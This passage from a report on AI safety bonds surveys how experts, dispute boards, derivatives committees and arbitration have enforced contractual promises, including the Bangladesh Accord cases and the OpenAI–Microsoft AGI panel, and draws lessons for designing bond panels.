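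Courts can be strict about whether an expert followed the agreed instructions. In *Veba v Petrotrade*, which the Commonwealth summarises, a buyer of 25,000 tonnes of gasoil had agreed to accept an inspector's finding on its density. The contract set a maximum of 0.876 kg per litre, and the inspector measured 0.8750. When the cargo arrived, its density turned out to be too high, and the buyer discovered that the inspector had not used the test method named in the contract. The seller argued that the inspector's method was more accurate and widely used. The judge considered this irrelevant because the parties had agreed to be bound only by the result of the specified test, and he refused to dismiss the buyer's claim. In *Shell v Enterprise Oil*, an expert had mapped the rock under the North Sea with a different computer package from the agreed one, and the judge held that it would be unfair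 to hold Enterprise to the findings.

Under this rule, if a bond specified the original MASK benchmark and the laboratory tested the model with MASK-Rectified, its certificate would probably not be binding, even if every specialist preferred the newer version. But if the laboratory used the right version and wrongly graded ten honest answers as lies, the result would bind the developer, even if those errors cost it the deposit.

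Many contracts make an exception to this rule for manifest error, but the exception is narrow. In *Veba*, one Court of Appeal judge confined it to "oversights and blunders" so obvious "as to admit of no difference of opinion". A developer could rely on it if the laboratory had added up the scores incorrectly. A challenge to the graders' decision to count ten evasive answers as lies would almost certainly fail, since competent graders could disagree about those.

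A dispute over the London Stadium tested the exception in 2025 and 2026. The owner of the football club West Ham United had a 99-year agreement to use the stadium that required it to pay the stadium's public leaseholder after certain sales of the owner's shares. An investor bought 27% of the owner in 2021, and the parties asked an expert, a senior barrister, whether that sale triggered the payment. The expert decided in February 2023 that the owner owed £3.6 million. A High Court judge found manifest errors in the decision and set it aside in February 2025. The Court of Appeal unanimously restored it a year later.

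Both courts applied essentially the same test. HSF Kramer's *High Court finds parties not bound by expert determination* reports that the High Court judge also required an error too obvious for any difference of opinion. An error is probably not obvious if a judge and three appeal judges can disagree about whether it is. According to RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations*, the decision stood even though the court might have read the contract differently. The test is equally strict for mathematical formulae, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds expert's determination not manifestly in error*.

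One of the appeal judges, quoted by Fenwick Elliott, added that an error must become obvious "after investigation limited in time and extent". A developer might therefore be unable to use the exception if it had to run the whole benchmark again to expose a laboratory's error. The judge allowed contracts to provide otherwise, so the parties to a bond could agree that a second laboratory's result is enough to show an error. They could also copy a clause from National Law Review's *English Court Clarifies Grounds for Challenge to Expert Determinations* that sends a decision with a manifest error back to the expert for correction. Such a clause might have saved time in the stadium dispute, where the challenge alone lasted three years, longer than the median ICC arbitration from start to finish.

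An expert can't decide questions that the contract didn't refer to them. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* explains that the High Court has the final say on whether the contract referred a question to the expert. If a laboratory certified both a model's score and the developer's "breach of its safety framework", a court could disregard the finding of breach because it was outside the laboratory's job. The case would be harder if the laboratory reported a test score and the developer insisted that "dishonesty rate" meant the model's underlying tendency to be dishonest. If the developer were right, the laboratory's mistake could be described as misreading the contract, in which case the score would still bind the parties, or as answering the wrong question, in which case it would not.

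### How Delaware tells an expert from an arbitrator

Delaware's courts distinguish an arbitrator from an expert by the authority the contract grants. The state's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (Traynor, 2023), drawing on a report by the New York City Bar. A typical expert may decide only a specific question of fact within their field, whereas an arbitrator has powers like a judge's and can decide every question of fact and law in the dispute and order a remedy. Courts also consider whether each side has a right to present its case.

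The parties' name for the decision-maker is some evidence of their intent, but Laster (2026), in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, treated even the phrase "arbitration award" as inconclusive. Sidley's *An Arbitration by Any Other Name Is Still an Arbitration* (2024) describes two cases in which the courts overrode the label, in opposite directions. In *Fortis v. Stillfront*, by contrast, the court agreed with the contract that the accountant was an arbitrator. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes*, suspect that the court would have decided otherwise if the seller hadn't insisted, until it lost, that the process was an arbitration.

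| Case | Label in the contract | Court's finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Penton* (2018) | "expert only and not as an arbitrator" | Expert | Label matched a narrow task |
| *ArchKey* (2023) | "shall act as an arbitrator" | Expert | Ordinary accounting adjustment, no hearing |
| *Cedres* (2024) | "as an expert and not as an arbitrator" | Arbitrator | Power over "all issues and disputes" about payment, court-like procedure |
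| *Stillfront* (2026) | "Arbitrator" | Arbitrator | Seller had argued for arbitration |
| *Georgia Security* (2026) | "deemed to be an arbitration award" | Expert | Limited calculation, no hearing or arbitration rules |

The classification determines how closely a judge will review the result. In *Terrell*, a former director believed he still had options to buy about a million shares under two earlier agreements, but the company thought a later agreement had cancelled them. That later agreement gave a committee of the company's board the "final and binding" word on its interpretation, and the committee sided with the company without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that the committee was not an arbitrator and treated its decision like an expert's. A judge therefore had to interpret the agreement without deferring to the committee. An appraiser's finding of value, by contrast, stands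 unless there was fraud, bad faith or similar misconduct.

So "final and binding" can mean quite different things in England and Delaware. An English court will normally let an expert's mistaken reading of a contract stand if it falls within the expert's mandate, but a Delaware judge will correct it. Delaware's approach is attractive for a safety bond while the commitments are new, because the laboratory's measurement would be hard to reopen but a court would decide publicly what the commitment meant. It also gives some protection against a developer that appoints its own safety committee as the expert, but only on questions of law, so the bond should still require the expert to be independent.

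Delay is the main drawback of expert determination. In *Georgia Security*, the seller of a video-monitoring business was entitled to up to $6 million more if recurring revenue exceeded $2.6 million. The buyer reported $2,436,639, and the seller said that at least $215,000 was missing, enough to cross the threshold. In June 2024, the seller asked for the accountant to calculate the revenue. In August 2026, Laster ruled that the court must first decide whether the buyer had withheld documents and broken promises about running the business. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton (2026) warn of the cost of this "two-front proceeding", which defeats the purpose of choosing an expert.

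In *Penton*, the choice between two accounting periods was worth roughly $16 million to the seller. Almost a year and a half after the seller first objected, the accountant's 45 days hadn't begun, and the parties were still waiting for a judge to decide whether the accountant could read their old term sheets. The judge ruled that the accountant couldn't, because the contract excluded such evidence. These cases probably make expert determination look slower than it is, since a decision that both sides accept produces no court judgment.

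A dispute about what counts as a lie could cause a similar delay. Mondaq's *Calculation or Interpretation* reports an April 2026 Delaware ruling on whether certain subscription add-ons counted towards recurring revenue. The buyer called this a calculation for the accountant, but the judge treated the meaning of the definition as a question for the court. Deciding whether an evasive answer on MASK is a lie raises much the same problem. A bond's drafters could attach graded examples, as Weinstein and colleagues recommend for company sales, and expressly give the laboratory authority to apply the definition to new answers.

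They should also specify the governing law. A 2016 survey that Laster cites in *Penton* found that only 24 American states still distinguished experts from arbitrators, while 22 no longer did. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an expert determination counts as arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act. Elsewhere in the United States, therefore, the same clause could give the laboratory's certificate the legal status of an arbitration award.

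### Meaning, testimony and bad faith

Technical expertise is little help when the parties disagree about what their contract means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, an engineer could confirm the model's "High" classification but would have no special insight into the wording of OpenAI's framework. The parties could appoint a lawyer as the expert, as happened with the London Stadium, but under English law they would have almost no way to appeal that lawyer's reading. That is a large risk for a developer with $50 million in escrow.

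Conflicting testimony is a bigger problem. In the example of unfinished outside testing, an expert could establish from the logs when the testers last used the model. But if the developer's staff said the testers had agreed to the release, and the testers denied it, somebody would have to question both groups and decide whom to believe. The accountant in *Penton* could not have heard them. A contract could give an expert the power to hold hearings, but it can't make unwilling outsiders attend.

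Resolving an accusation of bad faith usually requires both documents and witnesses. In *Stillfront*, the buyer of a video-game company had promised not to act in bad faith to reduce a later payment to the seller. If the buyer broke that promise, the contract created a presumption that it owed the maximum of $30 million, a penalty much like forfeiture of a bond. The seller accused the buyer of cutting marketing and shifting expenses to lower the company's profit. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the accounting firm BDO spent about a year on the case, ordered document production that ran to more than 10,000 pages, and held a full-day hearing. It found insufficient evidence of bad faith and made no profit calculation of its own.

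BDO could investigate the accusation, but by then the process had most of the features of an arbitration, including the delay. The same would happen if a beneficiary claimed that a developer had trained its model on leaked MASK questions. A laboratory might find that the model scored much higher on the published questions than on new questions of the same kind. That would be good evidence of contamination, but it wouldn't show whether it was deliberate. For that, the beneficiary would need the developer's training records and internal messages, and an adjudicator with the power to demand them.

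## How well do standing technical panels work when money depends on their ruling?

The members of a standing panel can follow the work from the start by visiting regularly, reading progress reports and getting to know both sides. An arbitrator or expert appointed after a dispute begins must learn what happened from people who already disagree about it. A standing panel can rule on a dispute within weeks or months, and under many contracts the ruling binds the parties until an arbitrator or a court overturns it.

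A panel for a safety bond might visit the developer every three months, learn how it tests its models, and know before a release which outside testers had not yet finished. Evidence on how such a panel might perform comes mainly from construction and from credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently abandoned their planned panel on artificial general intelligence within six months of announcing it.

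### Dispute boards on building projects

Colorado's highway department set up what was probably the first formal dispute board in 1975, for the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel. Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, says that claims over the first bore had cost the department around $50 million. The new board, made up of two engineers and a lawyer, had nothing to decide for more than two years, and there were only four claims in total, the largest for $550,000. The board may have helped, but the department was also determined to avoid a repeat of the first bore, and it presumably knew more about the rock.

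Many international projects now use standard contracts from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, which provide for a board to decide disputes. Under the 2017 forms, according to Pinsent Masons, the board must give a reasoned decision within 84 days of receiving the dispute, unless the parties agree otherwise. HKA's *A Second Bite of the Cherry* quotes an older FIDIC clause that gives the loser 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction if it wants to go on to arbitration. Otherwise, the decision becomes final.

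Missing that deadline can be expensive. Wolters Kluwer's *FIDIC Construction Contracts and Arbitration* describes a contractor that did not send a notice disputing a board's decision and later raised the same point about delay damages in arbitration. The arbitrator refused to reopen it. A losing party that does send a notice must still comply with the decision in the meantime, and Singapore's Court of Appeal has held that a tribunal can enforce this duty.

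If a beneficiary had challenged Grok Code Fast 1 on its release, a panel following FIDIC's timetable would have ruled by late November 2025, while xAI's limit on dishonesty was still in force. A typical ICC case would have taken until mid-2027.

### How often do boards settle the matter?

Promoters of dispute boards claim that almost every dispute ends at the board. Cyril Chern, an adviser to the Dispute Board Federation, said that boards resolve close to 99% of disputes within 90 days. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Dispute Boards Resolving Construction Disputes in Real Time* (2012) repeats the figure but calls its methodology "not entirely clear". *Dispute Board FAQs*, from the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, a non-profit that promotes boards, reports that 85–98% of rulings went no further.

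A survey of 231 projects that the Foundation presented in 2018 covered 512 rulings. The parties complied immediately with 66% of them and took 32, or 6%, to arbitration. Arbitrators overturned seven, which is 1.4% of all the rulings but 22% of those arbitrated. The second figure would be higher if some of the 32 cases settled before an award. Glover, who was the Foundation's president when he wrote his review, cites the 1.4% and calls the results "powerful evidence" for boards, but arbitrators never reviewed the other 480 rulings. In about 140 cases, the parties neither complied immediately nor went to arbitration. The losers may have paid late, settled for less, or decided that the sum was too small to fight over.

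California's transport department recorded whether the losing side accepted each recommendation. Its boards considered 1,182 issues and favoured the contractor on 48% and the department on 37%, with the rest split. The department accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them, so the losing side accepted only about half overall. Yet arbitration filings on the department's projects fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 a year in 2013–2017, after it made boards mandatory on large contracts. Many parties that rejected a recommendation probably still used it to predict what an arbitrator would decide, and settled.

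Florida's figures look even better. In a 2002 audit, projects with boards finished an average of 11.5 days late, compared with 105 days for those without. However, the audit's cost figures imply that the projects with boards were larger, averaging about $14 million each rather than about $8 million. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their contractors' experience.

The broadest evidence comes from King's College London's *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), which had 213 respondents, mostly individual practitioners and the companies that hire boards. The typical case took 76 to 90 days, close to FIDIC's limit. On other points, the practitioners were often more positive than the companies.

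| Respondents' experience | Individuals | Companies and similar bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Parties comply with binding decisions always or most of the time | 70% | 52% |
| Parties comply with non-binding recommendations always or most of the time | 66% | 43% |
| At most 10% of decisions go on to arbitration or court | 67% | 72% |
| The later ruling is at least sometimes substantially different | 21% | 32% |
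| They suspect the chair or sole member of bias at most 10% of the time | 83% | 48% |

About 65% of the individuals had sat on a board, so they were partly evaluating their own work. The companies' percentages rest on only 22 to 25 answers each, so the gaps on compliance could be chance, but the gap on bias is too wide for that. Of the companies that explained their suspicions, 70% cited a board member's relationship with one of the parties or its representatives.

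None of these surveys covers parties that refuse to have a board. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that parties routinely delete the board clause from standard contracts, and that some think a board only delays the final result. Glover cites a study of 454 projects in which parties to FIDIC contracts deleted or amended this clause more often than any other. In the King's survey, six of the seven companies that had considered a board and decided against it gave cost as a reason. Parties that keep the clause are probably already more willing to cooperate, which would raise the success rate whatever the board did.

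Boards therefore seem to rule quickly, and most of their rulings seem to end the dispute in practice. It is much less certain that the rulings are correct. A developer deciding whether to put $50 million under a panel's control would care about correctness as well as speed and finality.

### Pay first, argue later

The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives the parties to most construction contracts in England, Wales and Scotland a right to adjudication, a process that produces a quick ruling. Adjudication is a large-scale test of short deadlines and of rulings that bind until someone overturns them. It can't show the value of familiarity with a project, because it usually involves no standing panel. A nominating body, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, typically picks an adjudicator from its list after the dispute has arisen.

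Adjudicators in UK construction disputes have 28 days by default to reach a decision. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (2024), only 16% of respondents gave 28 days as the typical length of a case, while 48% gave 29 to 42 days and 32% said longer. The delays have not deterred parties, as ten nominating bodies received a record 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024. But most of the disputes were small compared with a safety bond. The most common value was between £125,000 and £500,000, and claims above £5 million were rare.

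Under a rule from *S&T v Grove*, a client that owes a sum because it failed to object in time can't start a second adjudication about the work's true value until it has paid. In *Henry Construction v Alu-Fix*, the client argued that it should not have to pay first because there was a genuine dispute about whether its objection was valid, but the judge refused to make an exception.

These rules encourage what the industry calls "smash-and-grab" claims, in which a contractor demands the full sum on its invoice because the client missed a deadline for objecting. In the 2024 survey, 63% of respondents named them among the most common types of claim. A safety bond could produce similar claims if its terms treated a late test report as a breach. A beneficiary might then collect $50 million because a report containing nothing alarming arrived two days late. Drafters should keep paperwork deadlines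 out of the main trigger, or attach a much smaller forfeiture to missing them.

Few adjudication decisions end up in court. Nazzini and Godhe counted 219 reported judgments on enforcement since October 2011, fewer than 20 a year. The specialist construction court enforced 77% of the decisions in full. The most common reason for refusal was an objection to the adjudicator's jurisdiction, followed by a breach of natural justice (an unfair procedure). Since a loser with no plausible objection would usually pay without going to court, the share of all decisions that are paid or enforced must be far higher than 77%.

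Trust is harder to measure. Construction Briefing's *Construction law* reports that 40% of respondents to an earlier King's survey had suspected an adjudicator of bias, which the appeal judge Lord Justice Coulson called "a truly startling message". The survey, published by Nazzini and Kalisz (2022), in *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, had 257 individual respondents, according to Kennedys' *The future of construction adjudication*. The 40% is a share of people and not of cases. Someone who had taken part in 50 adjudications, and suspected bias in only 1% of them, would have a probability of

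1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

of having suspected it at least once. So the figure is compatible with suspicion in a very small share of cases, and suspicion is in any event weaker than proof. It is still a problem for a forum whose rulings take effect before anyone can review them.

Paying first makes sense in construction because a contractor may go bankrupt while waiting for an arbitration to end. A victims' fund seldom needs money so urgently, and it might be unable to repay the money if an arbitrator overturned the panel's ruling. The terms of a safety bond could instead keep the money in escrow during the arbitration and require the developer to post a second deposit before its next release, so that undisputed money still backed its promise.

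### One ruling for a whole market

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a named company or government defaults. Thousands of swaps may refer to the same company, and two courts could easily disagree about whether, for example, a change in its debt terms counted as a default. A Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee therefore decides the question for all the standard contracts, under rules from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

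O'Malia (2025), in *Strengthening DC Governance*, argues that a single ruling is essential for clearing these swaps. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers, so conflicting rulings could force it to pay one side without collecting from the other. O'Malia is ISDA's chief executive and has an interest in defending the system, but the argument is sound. A single committee could likewise give identically worded AI safety bonds one meaning, which separate confidential tribunals can't guarantee.

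The committees' weakness is that banks and investment firms that trade in this market sit on them. A member that has sold swaps on a company saves money if the committee finds no default. These firms are on the committees because they understand the contracts better than almost anyone, but an outsider can't tell whether a member voted on the merits or to protect its own position. The equivalent for a safety bond would be a panel of rival AI developers, each of which might gain from a competitor's forfeiture or want a lenient precedent for its own next release.

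ISDA and the committees have tried to answer doubts about the system mainly by publishing more and by separating functions. ISDA (2012) introduced a public statement after each meeting, describing the issues considered and any resolution. In July 2025, the committees voted to give a new governance committee general control of their rules (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). The plan in ISDA (2025) barred the governance committee from taking part in individual rulings. Ashurst lists ten large banks, several investment firms and S&P Global among its members. In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global's Market Intelligence division would become the committees' administrator. An outside administrator is probably an improvement, but the separation is incomplete because the administrator's parent company also has a seat on the body that writes the rules.

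Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would also send questions about certain widely traded names to a committee automatically. For other questions, at least one voting member would still have to agree within two business days to take the case, or the committee would be deemed to have rejected it. A beneficiary of a safety bond should not have to depend on a panel member's willingness to hear its claim.

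The draft would also have committees publish a statement of the key factors behind a ruling, especially on new issues. The statement would leave out dissenting views unless all voting members agreed to include them, and it would not attribute opinions to particular members. Anonymity may protect members from pressure by clients and trading partners, but it also prevents anyone from comparing a firm's votes with its trades.

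Another proposal seems harder to defend. It would let a committee change the rules for a question it was already considering, by a supermajority vote and usually after a week of public comment, if the change concerned procedure, "market efficiency" or the general interest of the market. Voters with money at stake would then be deciding both the case and the rules for it. Some flexibility is useful when an unforeseen problem arises, and the change would apply only to that question, but a bond panel should have this power only if both parties consent.

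### The panel that was to verify AGI

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which Microsoft would otherwise have kept through 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain, and Microsoft to lose, if the panel confirmed AGI.

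Neither the announcement nor Fortune's report on the deal named any panel members, test or procedure, though the contract itself may have been more specific. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes two very different definitions of AGI that were already in circulation. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to a 2024 press report, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion.

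The kind of expert the panel needed would have depended on which definition applied. Accountants could help considerably with forecasting profits, but applying the charter's definition would take people who could compare AI with human workers across most of the economy. In February 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but did not describe either.

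On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The panel probably never ruled on anything, because it would act only if OpenAI declared AGI, and none of the statements Willison quotes mentions such a declaration.

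The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the new deal, so it isn't good evidence that expert panels fail. It does show that parties can avoid needing a panel by replacing a vague technical event with a date and a sum of money. A safety bond can't do this, because nobody knows in advance when a developer will break its promise. But the parties to a bond can name the panel members and agree on the test before anyone has a reason to want a particular answer.

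### What a bond panel would need

Keeping a panel familiar with the work is harder to do fairly for a safety bond than for a construction project. In construction, the client and the contractor both deal with the dispute board throughout the project, and both usually want the project finished. A bond panel would spend its visits with the developer's engineers and might meet the beneficiary only when there was a complaint. After two years of friendly meetings, the panel could find it awkward to rule that the developer must forfeit $50 million. The beneficiary should therefore have the right to send a representative to every visit, under a duty of confidentiality where necessary. Panel members should also do no other paid work for either side, although this may rule out many of the few specialists who understand the most advanced models.

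Regular contact would be most useful before a breach. In a 2010 survey by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, 81% of respondents who had used a board's informal opinions thought the opinions had helped avoid disputes, though most of those surveyed were Foundation members. In the example of unfinished outside testing, the developer could have asked a panel a week before the release whether the testing counted as complete. But a panel that had approved the release would be reluctant to find a breach later. The bond should let the beneficiary comment before the panel gives an opinion, and it should specify whether the developer may rely on that opinion.

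The 28-day notice is also worth copying, since it makes a ruling final unless the loser gives notice within that time. It may work badly if the beneficiary is a government agency. One company in the King's survey complained that public bodies contest every board decision against them, because their staff have no authority to accept a non-final ruling when public money is at stake. When an agency signs a bond as beneficiary, it should give a named official the authority to accept such rulings.

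Respondents to the King's survey most often put a board's total cost at $100,000 to $300,000. A similar panel would cost at most 0.6% of a $50 million deposit. That is about as much as the cheapest three-member ICC tribunal, but the parties would have to pay much of it even if no dispute arose. For a $2 million deposit, the panel would cost 5% to 15% of the sum. Smaller developers would do better to share a panel, which would also interpret consistently any commitment they had all made.

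## Has arbitration been used to enforce corporate safety promises?

The closest precedent for a safety bond comes from the clothing industry. In 2016, two international trade union federations took two fashion brands to arbitration, accusing them of breaking promises about factory safety in Bangladesh. Both brands settled, so the arbitrators never ruled on the accusations, but the unions obtained more than $2.3 million.

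### What the brands promised

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza garment factory in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a contract that eventually covered over 200 brands, 1,600 factories and two million workers.

Suppliers owned the factories, so the brands promised to use their power as customers. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs that a safety inspector called for, by fixed deadlines, and had to agree to commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the work. The inspector had to be independent of companies, unions and factories.

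A complaint about a brand went first to a steering committee of three brand representatives, three union representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to "final and binding" arbitration.

The Accord's arbitration clause was badly drafted. Levine and Ambast (2020) point out in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* that it named no seat, governing law, administering institution or appointing authority. (Levine was secretary to the tribunal that later heard the cases.) For procedure, the clause referred to a UN model law, which is a template for national legislation, instead of a set of arbitration rules. In the week of the signing, Roger Alford wrote in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) that arbitrators might only be able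 to review the committee's decisions for errors, because the clause described arbitration as an appeal.

### The two arbitrations

The unions accused both brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. One brand representative and one union representative from the committee investigated each charge by meeting the company and collecting documents. They agreed on some facts, including that one brand had no systematic way of managing its duties until early 2016. But the committee couldn't agree on whether either brand was in breach. In the second case, all three brand representatives rejected the charge, all three union representatives upheld it, and the chair told the unions they could take it further.

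They did, and asked for a declaration of breach, money for repairs to be held in escrow, and hazard pay for workers. The brands denied the charges and argued that the cases couldn't proceed, because the contract allowed an appeal only from a decision and the deadlocked committee hadn't made one. If the arbitrators had agreed with the brands, brand representatives could have blocked a case by tying the vote.

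The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The contract didn't say what form a decision must take, and its 21-day deadline suggested that nobody had expected a long written judgment. The tribunal considered it enough that the committee had investigated the charges, discussed them and recorded an outcome.

The brands called the defective clause potentially unworkable and could have caused more trouble over it, but they agreed with the unions on a set of UN arbitration rules, a seat in The Hague and a single tribunal for both cases. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered the cases. Even with this cooperation, the two sides couldn't agree on a presiding arbitrator, so the PCA's secretary-general appointed one. A developer facing the loss of $50 million might cooperate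 less.

The PCA's *Termination Order* (2018) and its press release, *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), give most of the dates.

| | First case (2016-36) | Second case (2016-37) |
|---|---|---|
| Unions file | July 8, 2016 | October 11, 2016 |
| Tribunal complete | February 3, 2017 | February 3, 2017 |
| Tribunal lets claims proceed | September 4, 2017 | September 4, 2017 |
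| Parties report settlement | December 15, 2017 | January 18, 2018 |
| Filing to settlement | 17 months | 15 months |
| Tribunal closes case | July 17, 2018 | July 17, 2018 |

The parties also disagreed about how to calculate compensation for hundreds of factories. The unions wanted each brand to pay one overall sum into escrow that factories and workers could draw on later. The brands wanted a ruling on liability first. The tribunal told both sides to address the method of calculation but not the amount. A safety bond would avoid most of this argument, because its terms set the sum, or a formula for it, before anyone complains.

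Both settlements came soon after the tribunal dealt with demands for internal documents. In the first case, it issued an order on document production on November 22, 2017, and the parties suspended the case the next day. In the second, it issued one a week before the parties signed their settlement. The prospect of handing over files may well have pushed the brands to settle, but they were also under pressure from the hearing due in March 2018 and the Accord's expiry in May.

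### What the unions gained, and what it cost

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). That is at most about $13,300 per factory. The brand also gave $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. When the unions announced the first deal, they mentioned only "substantial funds" (IndustriALL, *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). When the cases closed, IndustriALL (2018) put the payments at more than $2.3 million and reported that the brands had met all the terms. The tribunal kept the brands' names confidential.

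The second case may have had some effect before it ended. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs. A year later, one supplier had gone from about half finished to more than 90%, but many others were still near 50%. These figures come from IndustriALL, one of the claimants, and the inspectors were pressing for the same repairs anyway.

The PCA asked for initial deposits totaling €300,000 for the two cases, half of it from the unions. The two sides agreed to split the final costs equally, and the arbitrators worked at discounted hourly rates. The unions saved the most on lawyers, because Covington (2018), an American law firm, represented them for free with a team of six. At $500 an hour, six lawyers working full-time for about five months (4,600 hours in total) would have cost as much as the second brand's entire settlement.

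So a claimant with a good case and enough money for the deposit might still have been unable to afford the arbitration without donated help. Lawyers would be easier to find for a $50 million bond, since some would work for a share of the proceeds, but the beneficiary of a $2 million bond would face much the same problem as the unions.

### How the procedure changed

A new version of the Accord took effect in 2018 and filled most of the gaps in the arbitration clause. It specified the UN arbitration rules, Dutch law, a seat in The Hague and administration by the PCA. More than 180 brands signed it within months, which Levine and Ambast take as a sign that the arbitrations had not deterred companies from joining.

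In 2020, four labour-rights groups published model arbitration clauses for contracts between brands and unions similar to the Accord. One of the groups explained in Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020) that the Accord's procedure had proved "overly expensive, time consuming and less-than-transparent in practice". The clauses cover the choice of arbitrators, timelines, remedies, costs and transparency (Eudeline, 2020, *A New Model Resolution System Under Enforceable Brand Agreements*). One of the sponsors suggested adapting them to other kinds of labour agreement in the groups' announcement (Worker Rights Consortium, *Four Major Civil Society Groups Release Dispute Resolution System*). They would probably suit a safety bond better than a commercial model clause would, because their drafters had in mind disputes between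 a company and an advocacy group.

UNI Global Union's *GS Hoffman addresses international labour relations body about new rules* (2024) recounts that the two union federations also drew on their experience in the two cases to develop arbitration rules for international labour disputes. A *Timeline* (2021) of the procedure under the draft rules puts a sole arbitrator in place about 30 days after the PCA receives a claim. By comparison, forming the tribunal in the first Accord case took almost seven months.

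When brands and unions replaced the Accord with an International Accord in 2021, streamlined arbitration was only an option, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. The current version, the International Accord (2023), applies the new labour rules to every arbitration and requires a single arbitrator. It keeps arbitration in The Hague under the PCA. Before arbitration, a member of the Accord's staff investigates, the steering committee tries to settle the dispute, and the parties can choose mediation. The agreement runs until the end of 2026 and renews for three years unless a party gave notice by early October.

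This version still describes arbitration as an appeal from the committee's decision, the wording on which the brands based their objection in 2016. The committee must now issue a decision if its attempts at a solution fail, but a three-three vote would cause the same difficulty as before. If a safety bond has a committee stage, the claimant should be able to start arbitration after a fixed number of days, whether or not the committee has reached a decision.

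### Promises made to win merger approval

In European merger control, by contrast, the company makes its promise to a public authority. The European Commission may approve a merger on condition that the merged company, for example, keeps supplying a competitor without discrimination. Because policing such a promise can take years and the Commission has limited staff, it can have the company agree in advance to arbitrate with the firms the promise protects. The competitor can then bring a claim itself. Blanke (2019) describes a "steadily growing trend" of relying on arbitration in this way.

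A monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm, checks whether the company is complying. The trustee may follow one company for several years, so it could know about a breach that a competitor only suspects. According to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, only a handful of people and firms offer this service. Trustees qualified to monitor AI companies would probably be scarce too.

Arbitration supplements the Commission's powers. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking its commitments and in some cases withdraw its approval of the merger, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, so a company that refuses to deal fairly with a competitor risks much more than losing an arbitration. The unions in Bangladesh had no regulator with comparable powers over the brands. An AI bond in California would have some public enforcement behind it, but SB 53 caps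 penalties at $1 million per violation, far less than 10% of a large developer's turnover.

It is hard to tell how often competitors have used these clauses, because most arbitrations are confidential. Blessing reviewed 30 Commission decisions that provided for arbitration in *Arbitrating Antitrust and Merger Control Issues*, but the presence of a clause doesn't show that anyone brought a case. At least one dispute is publicly known, between the Italian broadcaster Reti Televisive Italiane and the pay-television company Sky Italia. The article *Beyond the prima facie effectiveness of arbitration commitments in EU merger control* observes that support for the method rests mostly on "vague allegations about the general advantages of arbitration". The merger cases therefore offer a useful design to copy, but only weak evidence that it works.

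### Who would bring the claim against an AI developer?

The unions were almost ideal claimants because they had signed the contract, held half the votes on the steering committee, and had the job of protecting workers' safety. A competitor in a merger case has a simpler motive, because it loses money when the merged company breaks its promise. Few people have either kind of stake in whether an AI developer finishes its safety tests.

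A rival developer would have the money and expertise to bring a claim, but it might sue to delay a competitor's product, or keep quiet for fear of a claim against its own bond. A government agency could afford the case, but it might be the developer's customer. If the developer had promised outside testers early access, they would be in much the same position as the protected competitor and would know at once if the developer shut them out. But they might depend on that developer for their next contract.

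A separate non-profit body with a duty to investigate and bring claims looks like the best choice, if it has a secure income. The International Accord funds its central staff by charging each brand between $250 and $100,000 a year, depending on size and other factors. At the top rate, five AI developers would contribute $500,000 a year. This would cover the claimant's half of even the highest ICC charges for a $50 million dispute, but leave almost nothing for lawyers or for finding breaches.

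### Who would do the inspecting?

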